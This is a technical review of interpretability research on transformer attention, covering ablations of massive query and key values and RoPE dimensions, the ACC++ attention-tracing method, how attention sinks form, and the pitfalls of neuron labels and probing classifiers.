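In many language models, a few query and key dimensions have far larger values than the rest. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) defines a dimension's value as massive if its size over the whole text is more than five times the average for its head. In models with RoPE, Jin, Mei and colleagues found concentrations of massive values in the queries and keys, mostly in slowly rotating dimensions, but not in the value vectors that attention retrieves. Models without RoPE didn't have these concentrations.

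To test what these dimensions do, they replaced the massive values in queries and keys with the average of the whole query or key tensor. They did this only while the model was reading the prompt, because continuing during the answer would have damaged its ability to write at all. The tasks fell into two groups. Some depended on the prompt: school maths problems (GSM8K), finding a number hidden in irrelevant text, and deciding whether a film review was positive. The others were yes-or-no questions about facts that the model had learned in training. The accuracies before and after, in per cent, include these:

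| Model | Maths | Hidden number (up to 128 tokens) | Film reviews | Facts: cities | Facts: art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 81.3 → 15.1 | 100 → 2 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 99.7 → 76.4 | 84.0 → 68.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 76.9 → 4.0 | 100 → 9 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 93.5 → 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.6 → 16.1 | 100 → 9 | 96.8 → 6.5 | 97.7 → 81.5 | 96.0 → 69.5 |

As a control, replacing the smallest values instead changed no accuracy by more than 3 points. The choice of replacement value made little difference. Llama3-8B's maths accuracy fell to 4.0% when the replacement was the mean, 1.6% when it was zero and 2.7% when it was the minimum.

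The experiment changes queries and keys directly, so its first effect must be on attention weights. Later layers then receive different inputs, so their content changes too. In absolute terms, the disruption hurts the tasks that depend on the prompt far more than the others.

It is less certain how specific the effect is. If the yes-or-no art questions have equal numbers of each answer, guessing should get about half of them right. Llama3-8B's lead over guessing would then have shrunk from 43.5 points to 14, a loss of about two thirds of its measurable knowledge. On the film reviews, which also have only two possible answers, accuracy fell to between 2% and 11%, far worse than guessing, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Llama3-8B's text on the reviews also became highly repetitive, and its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose to about 80.

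The control doesn't resolve this, because replacing a very small value with the average is a much smaller change than replacing a massive one. Random dimensions would have been a fairer comparison, ideally with changes of the same size.

A further test is more convincing because disrupting the massive values improved the score, which a general breakdown wouldn't be expected to do. Jin and colleagues added false context to the city questions, such as a statement that New York now belonged to the United Kingdom, and asked whether it was still in the United States. The intact Llama and Qwen models were right about half the time. With the massive values disrupted, both did clearly better, apparently because they answered from what they had learned instead of from the false statement.

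### Removing the fast-rotating dimensions

RoPE rotates some pairs of dimensions so quickly that they complete a full circle within a few dozen tokens. Chiang and Yogatama (*The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads for Long-Distance Retrieval*, 2025) reasoned that such pairs can't help a head find distant information. When the distance can vary by thousands of tokens, the angle between query and key could be almost anything, so a fast pair raises the right token's score at some distances and lowers it at others.

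The first test of the idea used a single head that learned to retrieve stored items, with and without RoPE. With RoPE, removing the fastest dimensions barely affected the loss, while removing the slowest raised it sharply. Without RoPE, there was no such difference.

They then turned to three language models with 128 dimensions per head. Each question came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They selected the heads that gave the documents more than half of their attention (ignoring the first token) and removed the fastest or slowest dimensions from those heads. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over trials with the answer in the 1st, 10th or 20th document:

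| Model | Intact | Fastest 16 removed | Fastest 32 removed | Slowest 16 removed | Slowest 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.7 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 19.9 | 0.6 |

A quarter of the dimensions can be removed with a loss of at most 2.2 points. The two groups are the same size, so this comparison is better controlled than one between massive and tiny values. It still lacks random sets of 16 or 32 dimensions for comparison, and the fast dimensions tend to have smaller query weights, so removing them has less effect.

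Removing the slowest 16 dimensions cut Llama's accuracy from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer was in the first document, but raised it slightly, from 48.6% to 52.0%, when the answer was in the last document, right before the question. So Llama could still read and answer, but it had lost the ability to retrieve from far away. OLMo behaved similarly. Qwen's accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was, so its result may reflect general damage.

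Since massive values occur mainly in slow dimensions, the two experiments disable much of the same part of the query and key vectors, and their results are consistent. Neither result implies that fast dimensions are useless. Chiang and Yogatama removed them only from heads that attend to the documents, and positional heads like those Barbero and colleagues found may well need them.

### Learning which units to keep

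Testing units one at a time fails when one unit can compensate for the loss of another. Suppose two units each add 5 to the score of one position and nothing to the score of its only competitor, and the scores are otherwise equal. The position has a weight of 0.99995. Removing either unit lowers the weight only to 0.993, so each looks unimportant, but removing both lowers it to 0.5.

Testing every combination of units is impossible, but an optimiser can search for a good one. Each unit gets a *mask*, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its activation or blends it with a replacement. Training pushes the masks towards zero while penalising changes in the result, and the units whose masks stay high form the selected set.

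Chiang and Yogatama trained such masks on the query dimensions of every head to preserve the head's output. Removing all dimensions with a mask below 0.5 changed average accuracy by less than 1.5 points in each of the three models. These masks cover the units that set attention weights, but a dimension that matters for a head's output can still be irrelevant or even harmful to the answer, so they then ran direct ablations.

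Haider and colleagues train masks for whole blocks, heads and single units together. A mask of 1 keeps the activation from the real prompt, and a mask of 0 replaces it with the one from the corrupted prompt. On three simple tasks, they could replace 85% to 95% of GPT-2 small's attention units, and the model still got between 96% and 99% of the answers right. Training took under six minutes. On Llama-3.2-1B, five runs with different starting values chose very similar sets of heads, which suggests that the choice isn't due to chance.

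The masks can't show which units direct attention, because they can't distinguish a unit's effect on the attention scores from its effect on the content. The method adds 55,465 trainable numbers to GPT-2 small. Each of the 12 layers needs one mask for each of its two blocks, 12 heads, 768 attention units and 3,840 feed-forward units, which accounts for 55,464 of those numbers. A layer has 768 query, 768 key and 768 value dimensions, so the one remaining number is too few to give them separate masks. The exact percentages also depend on GPT-2's arbitrary coordinates within each head. To find the units that direct attention, a researcher would need separate masks for queries and keys, and a penalty on changes in the attention weights.

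A mask also differs from an ablation because it shows that the selected units are enough when the others carry the wrong information. If two units are interchangeable, training may keep either one, so a discarded unit may work as well as a selected one.

### How ablations mislead

Later heads can hide the effect of an ablation by retrieving the same content. Kamath and colleagues suspected this happened when they steered features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researcher can check for this by running the ablation twice, once letting the attention weights of all other heads change and once freezing them at their values from the unablated run. If the output changes much more in the frozen run, other heads were probably compensating.

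Feed-forward layers still react to an ablation when attention is frozen, and Olsson and colleagues describe two ways this can distort the result. A feed-forward mechanism may draw on two heads but work reasonably well with one, so neither head seems to matter when removed alone. A head may also supply a nearly constant amount that keeps certain neurons in their normal range, so removing it disables them even if the head had no meaningful role in the task. The final normalisation can also mask a head's importance because it rescales the remaining heads' contributions.

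Strong ablations can break the model. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing more than three of the strongest induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B effectively ended its ability to recognise patterns in a prompt. However, the outputs were also broken, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the model lost this ability or could no longer answer properly. Such failures may occur because the ablation destroys an attention sink, which is a position (usually the first token) that receives most of a head's attention when the head has little to retrieve. Reading a sample of the outputs takes a few minutes and will often reveal the problem, as will testing the model on a second task that the units shouldn't affect.

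## Tracing attention back to the components that set it

Ablating a direction in the residual stream can show that a head relies on it to attend to a word, but not which component wrote it. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so if we hold one token fixed and ignore normalisation, the attention score splits exactly into one contribution from each component that wrote to the other token.

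### How ACC++ traces one attention weight

Franco and Crovella's method for finding these components is called attention-causal communication (ACC). Franco and colleagues refined it into ACC++, which explains one attention weight at a time. ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompts or sparse autoencoder. Their main test is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must complete "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" with "Kelly".

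The researcher first chooses a head and a pair of tokens. In GPT-2 Small, for example, one head in the tenth layer attends from the final "to" to "Kelly" and moves the name to the output.

ACC++ then splits the residual stream at "to" by component. Nine layers come before this head, so there are 118 parts: the embedding, the outputs of 108 heads and the outputs of 9 feed-forward blocks.

Next, it splits each part by direction. The singular value decomposition of the head's query-key matrix gives 64 pairs of directions, and ACC++ projects each component's output onto the 64 query-side ones. What one component writes in one direction is a *candidate signal*, which makes 7,552 candidates here. If component $c$ writes the vector $o_c$ at "to", its candidate for direction $r$ adds this amount to the score of position $m$, before scaling:

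$$C_m = \sigma_r\,(u_r^\top o_c)(v_r^\top x_m)$$

These amounts add up to the full score. The older method chose components and directions separately, so its signals covered more directions at once.

ACC++ ranks the candidates by integrated gradients, starting from equal attention weights. For attention to position $j$, a candidate's rank depends on

$$\int_0^1 \alpha_j(t)\Big(C_j - \sum_m \alpha_m(t)\,C_m\Big)\,dt$$

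where $\alpha_m(t)$ is the weight of position $m$ after multiplying all the scores by $t$. The expression in brackets is the candidate's centred contribution.

The last step removes candidates one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and recomputes the softmax each time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. ACC++ reports the removed candidates as signals. The threshold is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. With 15 tokens and $k = 2.5$, it is 0.17, or 2.5 times what each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. A smaller $k$ produces larger graphs. Franco and colleagues recommend a $k$ between 1.5 and 2.5 because the distribution of attention weights in their models bends in that range, separating nearly even attention from concentrated attention. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic.

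The method then repeats this procedure on the key side, where removing a candidate deletes what a component writes in one direction at every token the head could attend to. It therefore also finds components that lower the score of "Jack".

Many of the signals come from earlier heads, whose own attention also needs explaining. ACC++ therefore starts with the components that directly raise the probability of the right answer, explains their attention, and works backwards until there is no attention left to explain. The result is a graph for one prompt, with components as nodes and signals as edges.

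In models with RoPE, the rotation would normally give a head a different query-key matrix for each distance between tokens. ACC++ avoids this by applying the rotation to the token vectors first, which leaves one fixed matrix and one set of directions per head. The total score is still correct, but how it divides among the directions depends on the tokens' absolute positions, not only on the distance between them. Moving the same sentence further along in the text could therefore change the list of signals even if the attention weight stayed the same.

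### What greedy removal can miss

Franco and colleagues describe finding the smallest set of signals exactly as challenging, which is why they remove candidates greedily. They also compute the ranking only once, although the importance of each remaining candidate changes as others disappear. Suppose a head attends to a target word that has two competitors, and four signals lower the competitors' scores:

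| | Target | Competitor 1 | Competitor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A adds | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Signal B adds | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Signal C adds | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Signal D adds | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Score | 0 | −7 | −7 |

The target has a weight of 0.998. With three tokens and $k = 1.5$, the threshold is 0.5. Signals A and B share the top rank, and removing both lowers the weight to 0.909. Signals C and D come next. If the method picks C, the weight falls to 0.488, which is below the threshold, and the method reports A, B and C.

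Signal B wasn't needed. Removing only A and C lets the first competitor draw level with the target, which lowers the weight to just under 0.5. Removing B and D would have worked equally well, so the absence of D from the list doesn't make it less important than C. (With a single competitor this can't happen, because removing the largest contributions first always gives the smallest set.)

A researcher could find unnecessary signals like B by restoring each one in turn and dropping it from the list if the weight stays below the threshold. This takes little computation, since it only requires more softmaxes. The remaining list might not be the smallest possible, but every signal on it would be necessary to that particular explanation.

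The list also leaves out signals that reduce attention to the chosen word, because they rank at the bottom and the removal stops before reaching them. The graph therefore won't show a component that nearly turned the head's attention elsewhere.

### How much smaller the graphs are

Franco and colleagues compared the two methods on IOI and two other tasks. In one, the model chooses the pronoun that fits a name. In the other, it completes a range of years, such as "from 1732 to 17", with a later year. The figures are averages per prompt:

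| Task | Model | Nodes: ACC | Nodes: ACC++ | Edges: ACC | Edges: ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Pronouns | GPT-2 Small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronouns | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Years | GPT-2 Small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
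| Years | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

(A head can appear several times in a graph, once for each pair of tokens, so a graph can have more nodes than the model has components.)

The graph shrinks most in Gemma-2 2B, where it goes from thousands of edges to few enough for a person to read in an afternoon. It shrinks less in Pythia-160M, where 76 of 123 nodes remain on IOI.

A smaller graph isn't necessarily better, but two checks suggest that many of the components in the older graphs were unnecessary. The smaller graphs overlap with the circuits that earlier researchers identified for these tasks about as well as ACC's graphs do. Ablating the reported signals on IOI also changed the models' performance much more than ablating random signals did, although the ablations barely altered the residual stream (the cosine similarity before and after was close to 0.99). Removing the reported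 signals always brings the attention weight below the threshold, but that is weak evidence that the graph is right, because the method doesn't stop until this happens.

Most of the reported signals also use a single singular direction, which makes it easier to ask what each one means.

### Testing whether the signals have a meaning

A query-side signal has no meaning by itself, because it only affects attention through the keys it matches. Franco and colleagues therefore paired each query-side signal with the key-side direction it matches most strongly, and did the reverse for key-side signals. They searched 10,000 ordinary text sequences for the token pairs in which both directions were most active and gave the top 40 examples to a language model, which wrote a short description of what they had in common.

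A second language model then judged the description. It saw the 20 strongest examples mixed with 20 random ones and decided for each whether the marked tokens fitted. Franco and colleagues called a signal interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often on the strong examples, using Fisher's exact test and allowing at most 5% false discoveries. The signals came from 100 IOI prompts:

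| Model | Signals tested | Interpretable | Median accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and earlier researchers had measured 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features.

For the median GPT-2 signal, the judge accepts the description on about 17 of the 20 strong examples and 9 of the 20 random ones, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. For the median Gemma signal, the counts are about 16 and 12, with a p-value of about 0.15. So even a signal that passes the test as "interpretable" may have a description broad enough to fit nearly half of random text. Franco and colleagues say the test is meant to separate signal from noise and doesn't fully measure how good a description is. No human checked the descriptions in this test.

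It isn't clear why Gemma's share is so low. Gemma is the largest of the three models, so its signals may be harder to describe in one phrase. Unlike GPT-2, the other two models use RoPE, and its rotation may also blur their singular directions.

### One head, two sets of inputs

Franco and colleagues used the graphs to study how GPT-2 Small handles the order of names in IOI. The right answer is the second name in some prompts, like "Kelly" in the prompt about the garden, and the first name in others. When they grouped the graphs by similarity, the two kinds of prompt formed distinct clusters. Much of the circuitry was the same in both, but the head that moves the name to the output received very different signals.

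When the answer comes second, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers' language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. Another head attends to "Jack" and writes the same signal at the final "to". The name-moving head's query and key now match, so it attends to "Kelly". The description is fairly convincing because the examples that activate this signal most strongly include program code in which a variable ending in "Y" follows one ending in "X".

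This can't work when the answer comes first. The signals then have vaguer descriptions, such as "tokens in parallel structures that mirror an earlier element". An analyst who listed only the important heads would have found the same name-moving head in both circuits and missed the difference.

The result doesn't carry over to every model. Pythia-160M's graphs form smaller clusters that follow the wording of the prompt more than the order of the names. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the graphs separate first by name order and then by language, even though the languages share many components. The detailed explanation of "Kelly" is also based on one representative graph, which the researchers simplified using a language model's help.

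ACC++ can identify the feed-forward block that wrote a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused the block to write it. For some signals, the trace therefore ends at a block with thousands of neurons.

### Neurons that switch a head off

An analyst can look inside such a block for individual neurons that affect attention. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied a replication of GPT-2 Medium and found neurons that control how much of a head's attention goes to the first token. Every text began with the same special token.

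In the median head, the vector retrieved from the first token is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, the other tokens share the remaining 10%, and the head's output shrinks to roughly a tenth of what it would otherwise be. A neuron that increases attention to the first token therefore reduces the head's output without changing the relative weights of the other tokens.

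Gurnee and colleagues searched for these neurons using the model's weights. Let $w$ be the direction that a neuron writes to the residual stream, scaled to length 1, and let $k_1$ be the head's key for the first token. The neuron's score is

$$h = (W_Q w)^\top k_1$$

When active, a neuron with a positive $h$ adds to the first token's attention score. The key $k_1$ is the same for every text because the first token never changes and can't attend to anything after it. The researcher can therefore compute $h$ for every neuron and later head without collecting any examples.

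The score is computed for only the first token, so a neuron could have a large $h$ and still raise every position's attention score equally. Centring $h$ over a sample of other keys would correct for this.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the neurons by *path ablation*, which removes a neuron's output from the input to one head and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. This measures the neuron's direct effect on that head and prevents other heads from compensating. They sampled tokens from the second half of each text because early tokens have few tokens to attend to besides the first one.

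The main example is the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5. Removing the neuron's output when it was active reduced the head's attention to the first token and made the head's output larger. Five more examples show neurons that switch heads on or off. This is good evidence that such neurons exist, but it doesn't establish how much of the variation in a typical head's attention they explain.

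### How GPT-2 makes the first position an attention sink

These neurons work only if the first token has a key that queries can easily match. In most language models it does, and the first token acts as an attention sink. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced how the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, produces this sink.

GPT-2 adds a learned constant, or bias, to each query and key, so that $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$ and $k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$. Multiplying these out gives four terms. The two that contain $b_K$ are the same for every position $j$, so the softmax cancels them. The other two are

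$$(W_Q x_i)^\top W_K x_j \;+\; b_Q^\top W_K x_j$$

The second term doesn't depend on the attending token $i$, so if it is large for some position, every token will tend to attend there. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in most heads of the deeper layers, it is far larger for the first position than for any other.

The cause goes back to the first layer. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to encode its position. The first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with values more than 15 standard deviations from the mean in three of the residual stream's 768 coordinates. In later layers, $b_Q^\top W_K$ also has its largest values at these coordinates, so its product with the residual stream at position 1 is very large. Residual stream coordinates are arbitrary in principle, but training has given these three a distinct role.

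Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, taken equally from film reviews, maths problems and computer code. They measured how much attention tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first position, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11 of 12:

| Intervention | Attention to first position | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
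| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw position vectors' directions at the same point | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
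| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Ignore the three large coordinates when computing keys | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Ignore three random coordinates when computing keys | 0.563 | 100% |

For comparison, a head that spread its attention evenly would give the first position about 0.034.

The evidence that position creates the sink is very strong. Replacing the first position's vector removes the sink completely, while deleting the word at that position has almost no effect. Swapping the processed signals also lowers attention to the level it would have if spread evenly, which shows that later layers rely on the feed-forward block's output. The control for this swap is weaker than it looks, though. It exchanges the raw vectors' directions only in the amount that the block's output contains, so if that amount is small, the control would have little effect anyway.

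The evidence about the query bias and the three coordinates is less complete. Without the bias, the first position still gets about seven times its even share of attention, and without the three coordinates it gets about eleven times. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that something else must contribute. The first term of the score is an obvious candidate, since queries can also match the first key through $W_Q x_i$. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found work this way. The bias would then set a high default for every token, and the neurons would adjust it up or down. The two groups studied GPT-2 models of different sizes, though, so nobody has shown this in a single model.

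Skipping all the feed-forward blocks is the least specific of the interventions. It removes twelve blocks, not just the first, and disrupts everything else the model does. The researchers chose it because later blocks process the position signal in a similar but weaker way.

### Removing the sink from Llama 3

Unlike GPT-2, Llama 3 8B encodes position with RoPE instead of adding a vector to each token, and its queries have no bias. But it still has a strong attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) eliminated the sink by deleting the output of the first layer's feed-forward block only at the first token.

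Normally, between 85% and 100% of the heads in the affected layers give the first token at least 30% of their attention. After the ablation, which removed one block's output at one token, no head in the model did. The first token's residual stream vector is usually at least a hundred times as long as those of other tokens, but after the ablation it was at most twice as long. The measure counts only heads that reach the 30% mark, so although the ablation eliminated strong sinks, some heads may still have favoured the first token slightly.

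Researchers call these extreme values *massive activations*. They are in the residual stream, unlike the massive query and key values that Jin and colleagues disrupted. A head rescales each token's vector to a standard size before it computes a key, so the vector's original length has no direct effect. But when a few coordinates are thousands of times larger than the rest, they make up almost all of the rescaled vector. The first token's key is then nearly the same in every text and very different from all the others, so queries can easily match it.

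### Where the accounts agree and where they differ

In both GPT-2 and Llama 3, attention sinks form because an early feed-forward block writes extreme values at the first token, which cause later heads to attend to it. In GPT-2, it seems to matter little which word comes first. The Llama ablation can't show whether Llama's first block responds to the position or to the special token that begins the text.

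The query side must differ in Llama, which has no query bias to supply a constant preference. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that a feature active at every token could supply one by passing through $W_Q$, but they didn't test this. They also cite sinks in transformers without feed-forward blocks and in others without position encoding. So none of the parts they identified in GPT-2 is essential to sinks in general, and a method that removes the sink from one model may fail on another.

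The number of layers involved also varies. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablated two layers in Qwen2 7B and four in Pythia 410M, because these models build up their massive activations in stages. Gemma 7B reaches a similar imbalance by starting with very long vectors for all tokens and then shortening every vector except the first token's. In some cases, sinks survived the ablation even though other effects of the massive activations disappeared. Across models, the correlation between layer-by-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector and changes in the sink was only 0.58, so other causes may also contribute.

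Each attention head in OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS models has a learned score that absorbs attention without retrieving anything. This should make a sink at the first token unnecessary, but the middle layers still have one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suspect that the models also use the first token to supply a constant vector, which the learned score can't do.

Other experiments support the idea that massive activations act as constants, at least in some models. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set these activations to zero in Llama-2-7B, which raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.13 to 8,977. Setting them to their average values instead left perplexity at 5.13. The model relies on the values being large, but not on their varying with the text. Setting them to zero therefore disrupts far more than the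 attention sink.

In Gemma-2-9B, however, setting the massive activations to zero raised perplexity only from 6.38 to 7.09, and OLMo-2-7B had no activations that met Owen and colleagues' definition of massive. They measured perplexity in these tests, not attention, so OLMo-2 may still have an attention sink produced in some other way.

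## Working out what a small set of units does

Gurnee and colleagues knew what their neurons did because they had searched for neurons with one effect, increasing attention to the first token. More often, an analyst finds a few units and still has to work out what they respond to.

The analyst can read the inputs that activate the units most, predict a property of the input from the units' values, compare those values on matched inputs, or change the values and observe the effect. The evidence generally gets stronger in that order, although even changing the values can mislead.

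### Reading the inputs that activate a unit most

The quickest method is to run many texts through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate the unit, and look for what the top examples have in common. This is a good source of guesses, but the top examples are a tiny and unusual part of everything that activates the unit, and they depend on which texts the analyst used.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the sentences from one dataset that most activated unit 221 of BERT, an early transformer language model, strongly suggested that the unit responds to song titles. But among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. A label can also be too narrow. Some neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) seemed to respond to the names of one type of athlete, but the words with the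 highest average activation showed that the neurons respond to sport more generally.

A unit's label can be wrong because the unit is inactive where the label applies, or because it is active where the label doesn't apply. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked for both errors in 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fitted its label, and 50% of the examples that activated it fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday".

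These labels were supposed to be the best, with confidence scores of at least 0.8 out of 1. Each score came from ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Very few random texts contain "2001", so the mistake almost never lowers the score. To find it, the analyst has to write sentences containing "2001" and check whether they activate the neuron.

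Some labels are also too vague to test. More than 30% of the labels in the full collection contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" has the same problem, because counting its errors requires first deciding whether pasta is a related food item.

### Predicting a property from the units

A *diagnostic classifier*, or probe, is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations, while the network stays fixed. If a linear classifier can tell from two units whether a noun is singular or plural, those units contain that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the network may never use it, for example because it is left over from earlier processing. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent, since the classifier may be too weak to find it.

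To find which units hold a property, researchers often rank the units by their weights in the classifier and then test how well the top few predict it. Antverg and Belinkov show in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. They paired two classifiers with several rankings, including random and reversed ones, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of these, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its supposedly best ranking.

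A classifier can memorise words. If it sees "dogs" labelled plural many times, it can learn to recognise "dogs" instead of the plural. Researchers can check for this by giving every word a random label and retraining the classifier. If it also learns the random labels well, it is probably memorising.

Antverg and Belinkov also ranked units without a classifier by comparing each unit's average value for, say, singular and plural words. The top units in this ranking were not the best for predicting the property. But when the researchers modified units to see which ones the model used, this ranking did better than those based on classifiers. The units that predict a property best are therefore not always the ones the model uses most.

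### Attentive guidance and the lookup-table task

*On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (Baan, Leible and colleagues, 2019) used diagnostic classifiers to compare two groups of recurrent networks with the same architecture. One group was trained with *attentive guidance*, a method that trains the network to attend to a specified input position at each step. Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*.

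The networks had to apply lookup tables to strings of three binary digits. A table turns each of the eight possible strings into another string. Suppose table t2 turns 001 into 000, and table t1 turns 000 into 011. Given the input "001 t2 t1", the network has to produce "001 000 011", which is the original string followed by the result of each table in turn. The eight tables form 64 ordered pairs.

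Each table is arbitrary, so the network can only memorise it. The hard part is learning that a pair means applying one table and then the other. A network that memorises each pair separately can score perfectly in training and still fail on a pair absent from the training data.

With attentive guidance, the training loss has an extra term:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \log \alpha_{t,\,p(t)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of output steps, $p(t)$ is the target, the input position that the network should attend to at step $t$, and $\alpha_{t,\,p(t)}$ is the attention weight it gives that position. The loss at each step falls as this weight rises, from 0.69 at a weight of 0.5 to 0.01 at a weight of 0.99. In this task, the target at step $t$ is the $t$-th input symbol.

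Baan and colleagues trained five networks with guidance and five without. Each had 512 gated recurrent units, which are a simpler relative of the LSTM units in Lopyrev's network. The average accuracies were:

| Test | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| New strings for familiar pairs of tables | 21% | 100% |
| Pairs missing from training | 22% | 100% |
| Pairs with one table that training never combined with others | 5% | 93% |
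| Pairs of two such tables | 2% | 87% |

Guidance changes only the training, but it gives the network a lot of information about the task by showing which input each output depends on. Comparing guided and unguided networks is still useful for studying units, because both groups fit the training data but only the guided networks learned to treat the tables as separate steps.

### Growing a functional group

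Baan and colleagues expected the guided networks to use small groups of specialised units. To look for them, they trained a linear classifier on all 512 encoder units to predict which table the encoder had just read. They ordered the units by the size of their weights in the classifier, then added them to a set one at a time until the set reached 95% of the accuracy achieved with all the units. The resulting set is the *functional group* for that property.

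They did the same for the time step, meaning the position in the input, and for the gates in the decoder, which control how much of its state it replaces:

| Property | Activations | Group size without guidance | Group size with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current table | Encoder units | 35 | 2 |
| Time step | Encoder units | 40 | 2 |
| Current table | Decoder update gates | 52 | 22.2 |
| Current table | Decoder reset gates | 44 | 20.8 |

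In the encoder, guided and unguided networks differ mainly in how concentrated the information is. Using all the units, the classifier identified the current table 98% of the time in unguided networks and 100% in guided ones. In the decoder, much of the information was missing without guidance. Using all the gates, the classifier identified the table only about half the time in unguided networks, compared with 100% in guided ones.

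Two units can be enough to distinguish eight tables because the units take continuous values. Their two values define a point on a plane, and a linear classifier can distinguish eight well-separated clusters of points. If each unit could only be on or off, the pair could distinguish at most four tables.

The numbers 35 and 40 are harder to interpret. If many units carry the same information, the classifier may spread its weight across all of them, and the rule may add a unit that repeats what the set already contains. The smallest sufficient group could be smaller than 35. A unit's weight also depends on its scale, since a unit with small values needs a large weight to have the same effect. Baan and colleagues tried another way of measuring the units' importance, which seemed to confirm the same units but selected more units, and less consistently.

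### What the functional groups leave open

The units in these groups predict a property well, but they may not contribute to the attention scores. A unit that identifies the current table, for example, may only supply content to the decoder. The networks in this comparison compute their scores with a small neural network, as Bahdanau and colleagues did, so an encoder unit has no fixed share of a score that would show whether it contributes.

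Baan and colleagues have some evidence that the units matter. In guided networks, 93% of the units in the functional groups were among the 5% with the strongest connections. But Baan and colleagues didn't ablate the groups or measure their effect on the attention weights, and the two experiments they ran on the networks themselves were broader.

In one experiment, they replaced part of a guided network with the same part of an unguided one, froze it, and retrained the rest with guidance. Accuracy on the hardest test fell from 82% to 17% with the unguided encoder and to 12% with the unguided decoder. (These are averages over three networks, which is why the starting point isn't 87%.) Replacing only the encoder's word vectors had little effect. In the reverse swap, an unguided network with a guided encoder still got only 2% right. Guidance therefore changes both halves of the network, but each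 half is far larger than a two-unit group.

In the other, they kept only the 5% of units with the strongest weights, or about 26 in the encoder and 26 in the decoder. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 12.4%, then rose to 92.5% after 20 more rounds of training. They concluded that most of the other units contribute nothing to the solution. After retraining, 26 units in each half are enough to solve the task, but the original network must have depended on the others, because its accuracy fell so far without them. Retraining could have given the remaining units new functions. Without a random 5% for comparison, it's also unclear whether the strongly connected units were special.

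A guided network attends to positions in order, so the two time-step units are obvious candidates for setting the attention weights, and the two table units are candidates for supplying content. A researcher could test this directly by exchanging the time-step units' values between the positions of the two tables, but only where the network computes its scores. If the time-step units set the weights, the network should attend to the second table when it ought to attend to the first. Exchanging the table units' values in the same place should have little effect.

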